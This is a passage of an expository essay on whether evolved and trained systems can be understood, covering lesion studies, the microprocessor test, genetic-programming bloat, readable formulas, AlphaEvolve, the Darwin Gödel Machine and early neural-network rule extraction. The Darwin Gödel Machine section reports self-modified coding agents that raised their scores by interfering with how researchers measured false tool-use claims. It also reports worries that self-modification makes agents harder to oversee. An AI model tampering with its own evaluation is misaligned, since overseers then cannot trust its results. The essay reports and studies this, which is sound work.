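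The method also does not explain what any part does. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge this and describe the values as a guide to where to look. They used the values to pick out four neurons, then watched those neurons' activity during play to understand the self-connection. In this case a patient analyst might have managed with single lesions and one double lesion. It is an obvious puzzle when a connection matters more than the neuron it belongs to, and the double lesion would have solved it. In a larger network, an analyst would have far more pairs to choose from and might get no such clue.

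Later versions of the method cover more kinds of network. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used multiple lesions to track how each unit's contribution changes over time, because researchers do not know how reliably a unit's activity indicates its effect on behaviour. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to networks that produce images and text, where researchers more often remove parts one at a time.

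### The microprocessor test

When methods like these fail to explain an evolved network, the problem may be the methods rather than the network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that certainly has an explanation. It ran the Apple I and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that could run real games. Jonas and Kording could record and alter anything in the simulation.

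They also knew what a correct explanation of the chip would look like. The chip reads an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. This unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Students learn this in an ordinary engineering course.

In their lesion test, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that some neurons are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording called the finding "grossly misleading", because these transistors carry out simple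 operations, such as adding, that only one of the games needed at that point.

The other methods did little better:

- The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although those transistors had no direct connection with brightness.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.
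- A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real links. It also missed an obvious one, from the register that holds the results of arithmetic to the other registers.
- A method that summarises all the activity in a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which are both real but reveal little about how the chip computes.

These methods also fail on a system that has an explanation, so their failure is poor evidence that a system has none. But the test does not show that evolved systems have short explanations, because the chip's designers built it in layers, and a network that grew by accumulating useful accidents may not have any.

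Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain differs greatly from a processor and that nobody should generalise carelessly from one to the other, but they argued that most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It is far smaller, it has one type of transistor where a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it does exactly the same thing every time. They saw little reason to think that the methods would work better on brains. Biologists in other fields have taken the warning seriously. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, suggests that its field may be in a similar position.

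One could also object that the experiment was an unfair test of lesioning, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once and almost any serious fault will prevent it. Jonas and Kording conceded that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, but replied that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one function of a brain. People who study evolved networks often can isolate one function. For example, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues needed only a small edit to their simulation to move the food and find out what controlled a neuron.

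Fakhar and Hilgetag replied instead that Jonas and Kording had removed only one transistor at a time, and their own results show that this can matter a lot. But removing several at once probably would not have made the analysis of the chip succeed. The number of combinations of 3,510 transistors has more than 1,000 digits, and even perfect Shapley values would only rank transistors by their importance to Donkey Kong, without showing which ones together make up an adder. Kording still seems to have thought the approach worth pursuing, since he later worked with Fakhar and Hilgetag on both extensions of it.

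Jonas and Kording thought better theories would have been the most obvious help. If they had known from the start that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Thompson and Layzell had this advantage when they analysed the tone discriminator. They could recognise a multiplexer because engineers had used multiplexers for decades. Someone analysing an evolved neural network has far fewer familiar parts to look for.

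## Genetic programming and its overgrown programs

Genetic programming evolves programs instead of neural networks, and builds them from operations that programmers already know, such as adding two numbers or checking which is larger. Each operation in an evolved program is easy to read, but the program usually contains far more operations than the task needs.

### How program trees breed

Most genetic programming represents a program as a tree. The leaves are inputs and constants, and each of the remaining nodes is an operation on the branches below it. The formula (x + 3) × y has five nodes: the multiplication at the root, the addition below it, and the leaves x, 3 and y.

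The search starts with random trees, scores them and breeds the better ones. In crossover, it cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps them. For example, swapping x + 3 and y ÷ 2 between the parents (x + 3) × y and x − (y ÷ 2) gives the children (y ÷ 2) × y and x − (x + 3). In mutation, a new random branch replaces an old one. Every branch in this example produces a number, so the children always run, as long as the programmer has a rule for division by zero. Random changes to the text of an ordinary program would usually break the program.

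The second child, x − (x + 3), has five nodes but always equals −3. Crossover easily produces such roundabout code, and the search removes it only if it lowers fitness.

### Koza's case against simplicity

John Koza of Stanford, who did most to establish the method, bred populations of 500 to 10,000 trees. According to *Out of Control*, he found his best programs full of redundancy. Evolution often added a section to counteract a faulty one instead of removing the faulty one, as it did in the Space Invaders network.

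His spiral formula, which correctly classified about 200 points, is a good example. Some of it can be simplified by eye. It repeatedly adds two constants, roughly −0.125 and −0.16, where one would do, and it divides Y by Y, which always gives 1. It also tests whether 2Y is at most X + Y, which is the same as testing whether Y is at most X. But these simplifications still leave sines nested inside sines, and Koza had to go back through the formula's ancestors to explain it.

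Kelly remarks that almost any algebra student could describe the spirals in one line. The comparison is a little unfair, because the obvious short equation uses a point's angle from the centre. The evolved formula has no operation that gives an angle directly, so part of its length may come from the operations Koza supplied.

Koza did not regard the mess as a defect. He called parsimony, the preference for simpler solutions, a mere "human esthetic". He suggested that people like formulas as short as Newton's f = ma because they believe the universe is orderly and because short formulas are convenient to use. A computer can handle long ones without difficulty. He also thought the size and shape of a solution should be part of the answer, not fixed beforehand by the user. When he rewarded short programs from the start of a run, he got simple but mediocre ones. He had some evidence that it was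 better to let evolution find a working program first and trim it afterwards.

This is a good argument that evolved programs will not be simple unless someone selects for simplicity, but it does not show that they are impossible to understand. Kelly supports Koza with the example of a neural circuit in the crayfish tail, which looks needlessly complicated but works. He also reports that the circuit would work without a couple of its loops, which nobody could know without understanding the circuit fairly well.

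### Why the programs grow

Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) recounts that early researchers were baffled to find that, in long runs, the overwhelming majority of the code had no effect on what the program did. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

One explanation for bloat is hitchhiking, in which useless code spreads through the population because it is attached to a useful branch. Walter Tackett, who demonstrated this in 1994, also found that programs grew faster under stronger selection and did not bloat when the search ignored fitness.

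In 1998 William Langdon and Riccardo Poli explained the growth of programs by counting. Once a search stops finding better programs, it mostly finds new ways of writing the best one it has, and there are more long ways than short ones. For example, with only the inputs X and Y and the operations + and −, one single-node tree gives X, no three-node tree does, and 12 five-node trees do, including X + (Y − Y) and Y − (Y − X). A search that moves among equally good programs therefore tends to drift towards longer ones.

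Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed in 2007 that crossover is partly responsible for the growth in program size. Repeated crossover produces many very short programs. If these are too short to do the task, selection removes them, and the average size of the survivors rises.

Other researchers, including Banzhaf, argued in the 1990s that useless code protects a program from damage. Suppose a program has 10 nodes that matter and 10 in a branch that never affects the output. If crossover picks a node at random, it has a 50 per cent chance of doing no harm. With 90 nodes in that branch, the chance rises to 90 per cent. The extra nodes don't improve the program's own score, but more of its offspring keep that score. They also make improvements rarer.

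Tackett's finding that bloat requires selection does not favour any of these theories, because all four depend on selection. The protection theory has more specific support from several studies, which found that crossover and mutation are more likely to harm offspring than to improve them, and that a large share of crossovers leave fitness unchanged.

Banzhaf and Bakurov expected programs to grow more when crossover was common and mutation rare, but in their experiments programs grew more when mutation was common. They suggest that mutation was more destructive than crossover, so programs needed more protection from it. The result counts against crossover as the sole cause of bloat. It is weaker evidence that programs grow for protection, because mutation can also enlarge trees directly if the new branches tend to be bigger than the ones they replace. The theories are compatible, and all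 four processes may contribute.

### A binary search inside 50 nodes

In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues set out both to evolve programs that find a given number, the key, in a sorted list and to understand those programs. They did not reward shorter programs, because they wanted to be able to analyse code of any size.

They wrote a loop that ran a fixed number of times and then returned the value of a variable called INDEX. Evolution had to produce the instructions inside the loop. These instructions could also use two variables, M0 and M1, which started at the first and last positions in the list. They could also use the midpoint between M0 and M1, rounded down. For a list of 5,000 numbers, the loop ran only 13 times, so a program could not check every number.

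In each generation, 250 programs searched for every number in sorted lists of every length from 2 to 100. A program's error was the distance between the position it returned and the right one, and lower fitness was better:

fitness = average error × (1 − 0.5 × exact answers / searches)

Getting 300 of 1,000 searches exactly right reduced a program's average error by 15 per cent. Rewarding near misses let evolution improve programs before any of them worked.

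Of 50 runs, 35 produced programs that made no errors in tests on random lists of up to 5,000 numbers. These programs had between 42 and 244 nodes. Seven other runs produced programs that failed on a single key, usually the first or last in the list.

Wolfson and colleagues simplified one perfect program by hand, from 50 nodes to 14. On each pass, the shortened version does this:

1. Set INDEX to the midpoint of M0 and M1.
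2. If the key is larger than the number at INDEX, set M0 to the midpoint, then set INDEX to M1.
3. Otherwise, set M1 to the midpoint.

This is binary search, which first-year students learn. It checks the middle of the list, determines which half contains the key, and repeats on that half. The instruction INDEX := M1 at the end of step 2 seems pointless, because the next pass immediately gives INDEX a new value.

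The table shows the program searching for 21 in the list 5, 8, 13, 21. The positions are numbered from 0, so the right answer is 3. A list of four numbers allows two passes.

| Pass | M0 and M1 at the start | Midpoint | Number there | M0 and M1 at the end | INDEX at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

Without INDEX := M1, the program would return 2, the position of 13. More passes would not help, because the midpoint of 2 and 3 rounds down to 2, so M0 would not change. The instruction matters only on the last pass, when the search has narrowed to two neighbouring positions and the key is in the second. In this list, the instruction is also needed to find 8, but not 5 or 13.

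Anyone can state this instruction's causal role exactly and check it by deleting the instruction, whereas Hillis could not explain the instructions in his sorting programs.

Wolfson and colleagues then made the task harder by no longer supplying the midpoint. Only 12 of 50 runs succeeded, and every successful program had evolved its own formula for a midpoint.

### Comparing independent solutions

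Simplifying programs by hand is slow, so Wolfson and colleagues also cleaned up the 35 perfect programs automatically. Their rules made safe local changes, such as deleting an instruction that sets INDEX to itself. Afterwards the programs had between 17 and 175 nodes. The smaller ones were quite easy to understand, but the larger ones were still "difficult to analyze or even to follow".

They therefore built a tool, G-PEA, that compares programs from separate runs. If similar code turns up in several independently evolved programs, it probably does something important. Biologists reason similarly about stretches of DNA that many species share.

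Wolfson and colleagues first defined the task of a piece of evolved code by what must be true before it runs and what will then be true afterwards, without reference to what a designer intended. In binary search, for example, a piece of code may start with the key between M0 and M1, and finish with the key still between them but the gap smaller.

G-PEA gives every pair of code fragments a distance from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (no sign of similarity). It works upwards from the smallest branches. To compare "if B, do X, otherwise do Y" with the single instruction Z, one of its calculations is:

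distance = ½ × distance(X, Z) + ½ × distance(Y, Z)

The halves come from assuming that B is true half the time. If X is the same as Z and Y is unrelated to Z, the distance is 0.5. Other rules cover other operations, and G-PEA uses the lowest result. It then looks for groups of fragments, with at most one from each program, in which every two fragments are within 0.3 of each other.

The groups that Wolfson and colleagues describe each contain fragments from six or seven of the 35 programs. In one group, the fragments move M1 down to INDEX when the key is smaller than the number there, a standard step in binary search. In another, they do nothing if INDEX is already at the key, and otherwise move INDEX to the midpoint. In the programs that used this second kind of code, earlier instructions had set INDEX to M1, so the code, which at first seemed unimportant, was checking whether the key was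 in the second of two remaining positions. These programs had evolved a fuller version of the odd instruction in the 14-node program.

In a third group, G-PEA placed a 41-node fragment with a 20-node fragment that did exactly the same thing. The longer fragment repeatedly tested the same condition inside the branches of that test, but it could be understood by reading the shorter one.

G-PEA relies mainly on how the code is written, because no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing. A person still has to work out what each group does. Similar code is not always important, since two of the six fragments in the INDEX group never ran. The approach also needs many successful programs that share a strategy, so it would have been less useful for the robot controllers C1 and C2, which did the same job differently.

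### Stripping out ineffective code

Banzhaf and Bakurov's method works on a single program and compares what its branches compute, however they are written. They treat the whole tree as the genotype and the part that affects the output as the phenotype. To extract the phenotype, the method:

1. records the output of every branch on all the training data;
2. finds pairs of branches with the same outputs;
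3. takes the largest such branch and replaces it with the smallest branch that matches it;
4. repeats this until no pairs are left.

For instance, a tree might contain x + x + x in one place and 3 × x in another. The method would replace the first with the second, but a rule that looked at one branch at a time might not detect that the two are equivalent.

They tested the method on five real data sets, including house prices and concrete strength, with no limit on tree size. Removing ineffective code made programs two to three times smaller on average. The remaining code also grew over the generations, though much more slowly than the full trees.

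A looser version also merges branches whose outputs are close but not identical. It shrank programs by a factor of 10 to 20, but it changes what they do. It improved the population's average fitness but made the best programs, the ones people would want to use, worse. For one of the best programs, the stronger settings left a single node, which Banzhaf and Bakurov concede is of little use. The 20-fold reduction is therefore a poor measure of how much of an evolved program is padding, and a two- to three-fold reduction is a better estimate for these runs.

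Even the stricter version guarantees the same outputs only on the training data, apart from small rounding errors. If an input x is always 0 or 1 in those data, the method may replace x × x with x, and the simplified program will give the wrong result when x is 2. Banzhaf and Bakurov argue that smaller programs are easier to interpret, but they did not ask anyone to interpret them.

### Formulas that people are meant to read

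Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Genetic programming is one of the main methods, and people now often choose it because they can read the resulting formula. *VERaiPHY* (2026), on machine learning in physics, says that understanding a relation may matter as much as predicting from it. Koza treated simplicity as a human taste that evolution could ignore, but it has become one of the aims of symbolic regression.

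Researchers usually measure readability by counting nodes. *GESR* (2026) compares search methods by the size of their formulas, using only problems that all of them fit almost perfectly. Accurate formulas can still be long. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) compared methods on data generated from known physics formulas. Operon was one of the two most accurate methods, but its median formula had 50 nodes, as many as the binary search program had before Wolfson and colleagues simplified it.

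Tests on people suggest counting nodes is a crude measure of interpretability. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), participants rated how easy 25 expressions were to understand. They found longer and nested expressions harder, but gave different ratings to expressions of the same size.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, ran a larger test, with 334 respondents and 2,672 answers. Some questions asked what a formula's output would be for given inputs. Others asked how it behaved as one variable changed, for example whether it was ever negative. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted this equation to the results:

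score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Non-arithmetic operations are powers, roots, sines and cosines, and a nesting is one of these applied directly to another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, and taking a sine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if it is the sine of a cosine. A sum of five variables therefore scores higher than sin(cos x), 75.3 against 66.2, even though it has nine nodes and sin(cos x) has three.

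Small penalties still add up in a long formula. By the same equation, a sum of 80 variables would score about 8, although the survey did not test anything that long. The equation is a rough guide, since it accounts for only about half of the variation in scores, but it suggests that shortening a formula may not help if the shorter version has more nested functions. When Virgolin and colleagues ran standard simplification software on their evolved formulas, the gains in readability were small and inconsistent.

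A change meant to make a formula easier to interpret can make it longer. *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair* (2025) evolves rules for scheduling appointments and repairs formulas whose units do not make sense, such as one that adds a time to a number of people. The repairs made the rules larger than those from standard genetic programming.

Others leave the formula alone and ask a language model to explain it. *EvoSpeak* (2025) does this for evolved scheduling rules, which practitioners often find hard to interpret. Such explanations may be fluent but wrong. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, therefore had one language model describe a formula in words and another rebuild the formula from the description alone. If the rebuilt formula's outputs differed too much from the original's, the first model wrote a more detailed description. The explanation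 passed in 84 per cent of 250 runs, but in only 62 per cent of those on the hardest dataset, even though no formula had more than 17 nodes.

Passing this test shows that a description is accurate, but not that it helps anyone. A description that only puts the formula into words, symbol by symbol, would pass. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave tests with people for future work.

They also found a formula that was easy to read but misleading. The data came from this equation:

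y = √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²)

The search returned y = x₁x₂, which has three nodes and accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the data. All 50 attempts to explain it passed. But the formula leaves out x₀ and x₃. If x₂ is 0, the formula gives 0, while the true value is larger than x₀. Someone who understood the formula perfectly would still be wrong about the process that produced the data.

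## Evolved designs made of parts engineers can read

Koza thought genetic programming was distinctive mainly because it evolved programs. In a foreword to Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues' *Genetic Programming* (1998), he dismissed strings of bits and lists of network weights as "surrogate structures", because people don't normally program computers with them. He preferred programs because they can do more, but the choice also affects how easily people can read the results. Thompson evolved circuits in raw silicon, and his tone discriminator came to depend on a physical effect that nobody has identified. If evolution can use only parts that engineers already understand, the design can't depend on an unknown effect, although how the parts work together may still be unclear.

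### Growing a circuit from a wire

Koza's group evolved analogue circuits in a simulator, using resistors, capacitors, inductors, diodes and transistors. One task in Koza, Bennett and colleagues' *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* resembled Thompson's. The circuit had to output 1 volt for tones near 2,560 Hz, half a volt for tones near 256 Hz, and nothing for other tones. Koza's group supplied capacitors and inductors, which can set a delay, whereas Thompson had refused to supply any parts that could do so.

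A circuit usually contains loops and a program tree does not, so the group evolved trees of building instructions. Every circuit starts from an "embryo", which has an input, an output, a few fixed resistors and at least one wire that the instructions can change. For example, four instructions could turn one wire into a simple filter:

1. L turns the wire into an inductor.
2. SERIES adds a copy of the inductor, with a new wire between the two.
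3. T_GND adds a branch from the new wire to ground (0 volts).
4. C turns the branch into a capacitor.

Other parts of the tree add and subtract random numbers to set the size of each component. A simulator then calculates the finished circuit's behavior, and the fitness measure compares that behavior with the target.

Evolution could use only the physics in the simulator, so a diagram of an evolved circuit, with its component values, describes everything the circuit relied on.

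### A filter from 1917

One task was to evolve a low-pass filter that passed frequencies below 1,000 Hz and blocked those above 2,000 Hz. One run produced a "ladder", a row of inductors between input and output with capacitors leading from the row to ground. George Campbell of AT&T patented the ladder filter in 1917, according to *Genetic Programming is an Automated Invention Machine*, which lists patented inventions that genetic programming has reinvented. Campbell's patent describes a line of repeated sections, each with one inductor and one capacitor, one in the line and the other across it. Koza's group recognised the design because the evolved circuit's diagram fitted this description.

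Recognising the evolved circuit as a ladder was enough to explain it, because engineers had known for decades how ladders work. An inductor opposes fast changes in current, while a capacitor gives them an easy path to ground. Doubling the frequency doubles the inductor's opposition and halves the capacitor's, so well above the cut-off each section passes about a quarter as much as before. A ladder with three sections passes about a sixty-fourth as much. The SERIES instruction probably helped produce the ladder, since copying parts makes it easy to build repeated sections.

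Koza, Jones and colleagues' *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* reports that genetic programming had infringed, improved on or duplicated the function of 21 patented inventions. Six were circuits patented after 2000, and all 11 full runs on those six succeeded. But a circuit can duplicate an invention's function and work in a completely different way, so the total doesn't show how many circuits people can explain.

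One of the six is a circuit whose output follows the cube of its input. Koza, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter printed it next to the patented version in *Scientific American* in 2003. The evolved circuit was more accurate, but they acknowledged that nobody understood how it worked. At least one of its transistors did nothing useful. It is a clearer example than Thompson's of a system that is hard to understand as a whole, because engineers know exactly what each part does. As with Hillis's programs, nobody appears to have published a serious attempt to analyse it.

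To speed up the search, Koza's group later let evolution insert small groups of components that engineers often use, such as the current mirror, a pair of transistors that copies a current. This should also make the results easier to read, because engineers already know what a current mirror normally does. Evolution sometimes divides a problem into sensible parts without this help. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter* reports that it did this when designing a circuit to send low frequencies to one loudspeaker and high frequencies to another.

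An evolved design made of familiar parts can still go wrong if the fitness measure is badly chosen, but the problem may be easier to diagnose. Koza and colleagues warn that if an amplifier's score gives equal weight to amplification, distortion and bias (an unwanted constant voltage), a plain wire scores very well because it adds no distortion or bias, even though it doesn't amplify. An engineer would see the problem immediately from the circuit diagram.

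### Programs edited by a language model

Crossover and mutation normally change a program without regard to what its code means. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead uses large language models, which have learned from code that people wrote. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

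1. Choose a parent program from a database, along with other programs that scored well.
2. Give these to a language model, with their scores and any background information.
3. Ask the model for edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to replace it with.
4. Apply the edits, then run and score the new program.
5. Add the program and its score to the database.

The user can also ask a language model to grade programs for simplicity, which makes readability part of the fitness measure.

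An early version of AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are free, it can't accept more jobs, and the free processors are wasted. For each machine that could run a job, the rule calculates:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Google's scheduling system, Borg, favours the machine with the highest score, although it has other objectives too. The table gives the scores for a job that needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

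| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 4 cores, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The last two terms of the formula add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. These terms make the third machine a worse choice, because two such jobs would use all its cores and leave 32 GB of memory unusable. The first two terms favour machines with more spare capacity.

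The formula shows what the rule does, but not why it works so well. A common rule of thumb for packing is to use the fullest container that still has room, while this rule prefers emptier machines. Whether that is a good choice depends on the jobs Google runs. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator, using records of past workloads and then recent ones that the search had not used. After Google adopted the rule, they measured an average saving of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google had been using the rule for more than a year by May 2025.

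The alternative was deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the choice. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's rule performed better and was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they considered essential for such an important system. They add that the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so it can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. But this protection comes from how Google used the rule, so a neural network used the same way would have had it too.

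The scheduling rule takes only seven lines of code, but AlphaEvolve can evolve programs with hundreds. One of these searched for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers called matrices. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve added several kinds of random noise, penalties for large values and for values far from whole or half numbers, and other features. The number of adjustable settings rose from two to 13. Many of the additions have comments in English, including one that gives helping exploration as the reason for some of the noise. These comments make the program much easier to follow than Koza's spiral formula. However, they give only the language model's stated reasons, and someone would have to remove an addition to find out whether it helps.

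The program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. Anyone can check the new method by algebra without understanding the program that found it.

### What happens over longer runs

In *AlphaEvolve*, a May 2026 progress report from Google DeepMind, the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes an evolved circuit design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. The report does not explain the design, though a good explanation may exist. An earlier change to a Google chip was easier to follow because the AlphaEvolve system had only removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers checked the result.

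Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Beyer (2026) promises in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that AlphaEvolve returns "human-readable, optimized code". Open-source successors include *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and EvoX (March 2026), which changes its own search strategy during a run.

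Nobody seems to have tested how well people can read the code these systems produce after long runs. The closest evidence is in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 121 runs of four such systems, including EvoX, with 100 rounds of changes in each run. On mathematical problems, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70 per cent more numerical constants. On programming contest problems, where the starting programs were large, neither the length nor the number of constants changed much.

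That is modest growth compared with the bloat in genetic programming, though 100 rounds is a short run. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so a person could read every step that led to it. The extra constants are harder to interpret, because a reader can see that a program multiplies something by 0.37 but may not know why the value isn't 0.4.

Many of the later improvements came from adjusting such constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from partway through the mathematical runs and tuned only their constants, with 24 trials for each program. In 13 cases, this equalled or beat the best score of the whole run. They also found that about 30 per cent of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. A long record of changes may therefore contain few new ideas, and reading all of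 it could waste a lot of time.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found programs that did well on the public tests without becoming better at the task. When they rescored some of the contest programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. Readable code may help someone notice overfitting, but they also have to understand what the evaluator rewards. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve gave them valid solutions.

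### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this kind of search to the program that makes the changes. It evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model use tools to read, write and run code. The name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a proposed program that would rewrite itself only after proving that a change would help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice, so they tested each change instead.

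The system started with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, usually one with a high score and few offspring. That agent examined records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposed a new feature, and added it to its code. The system added the new version to the archive if it worked and could still edit code.

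After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were ordinary software improvements, such as letting later agents view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or try a task several times and ask a language model to choose the best attempt.

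Hillis thought it made little sense to ask what a line of an evolved program was for. In these self-modifying agents, each change starts with a written description of the feature it should add, so the new code at least has a stated purpose. Zhang and colleagues still worried that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic" and make the agents harder to oversee. They ran the agents in isolated environments and kept a record of every change.

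The record proved useful when the researchers asked the system to correct a fault in which agents falsely claimed to have used tools. Some new versions reduced the fault, but others got better scores by interfering with how the researchers measured it. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which ran the project with the University of British Columbia, says the record allowed the researchers to catch this quickly. It adds that this case was easy to detect and that preventing such behaviour needs more work. A record also helps only if someone reads it, which becomes much harder as the number of changes grows.

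Newer systems can change more of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Hyperagents (2026), described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, leaving people less time to review a change before the agent uses it.

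Reading an agent's code also doesn't explain the language model inside it, which the Darwin Gödel Machine never altered. Zhang and colleagues tested the original agent and the best evolved one on SWE-bench, running each with different language models. The table shows the share of tasks each combination solved.

| Language model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% |
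| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved code helped with all three models, adding about 40 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 10 with o3-mini. Nothing in the code explains the difference, because it comes from the neural networks that the code calls. Those networks are not the sparse kind that some researchers train to be easier for people to read.

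An engineer can understand Google's scheduling rule without understanding the language model that wrote it, because the finished rule runs without the model. This holds even though nobody can fully explain how the model came up with the rule. The coding agent, however, calls its language model at every step, so a full explanation of what the agent does would have to include the model.

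## Small trained networks explained in full

The gradient training used for language models can also train networks small enough to try to explain completely. Researchers began trying long before language models became useful.

### Hidden units and extracted rules

Backpropagation made neural networks popular in the mid-1980s. Critics soon called them black boxes because people could inspect only their weights, not a list of rules like the one an expert system of the time could give for its conclusions. Researchers responded by studying the hidden units between a network's inputs and outputs.

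In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people in three generations. Given a person and a relationship such as "father", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input, so nothing in the input showed who belonged to which family. These inputs fed six hidden units, and Hinton could tell from their weights what some of them did. One separated English people from Italians, another tracked the generation, and another the branch of the family. The generation helps because the father of someone in the middle generation must be in the oldest. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got most or all of the other four right, depending on its random starting weights.

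NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, learned to pronounce English text. It had 80 hidden units and more than 18,000 weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activity of the hidden units for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then grouped similar pairings together. Vowels fell into one large group and consonants into another. Three networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with completely different final weights but nearly the same groups. The groups show how NETtalk organised sounds, but they don't explain how it chose which sound to produce.

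Other researchers tried to turn networks into rules. Suppose a unit has three on/off inputs with weights of 4, 3 and 3, and switches on when the total reaches 5. Any two inputs are enough, so "at least two of the three" describes the unit completely. A program can look for such rules by trying every combination of inputs, but each extra input doubles the number of combinations, as it does when calculating exact Shapley values.

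Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik avoided that search in 1996. Their program, Trepan, fed the network chosen inputs and built a decision tree that approximated the network's answers, without examining the hidden units. In a test on recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, the network was right about 94 per cent of the time and the tree about 91 per cent, and they agreed in about 92 per cent of cases. The tree was therefore a fair summary of the network's behaviour, but it did not show how the network produced it. A tree would also be little help with a network that recognises photographs, because the rules would have to refer to thousands of separate pixels.

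*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". This is more ambitious than labelling hidden units or imitating outputs. Its best-known success is the explanation of a network that does one kind of addition.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Large language models are transformers with many layers. The network turns each number into a list of 128 values, and an attention stage combines the lists. A layer of 512 neurons processes the result, then an output stage scores each of the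 113 possible answers, and the network picks the one with the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those sums right but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

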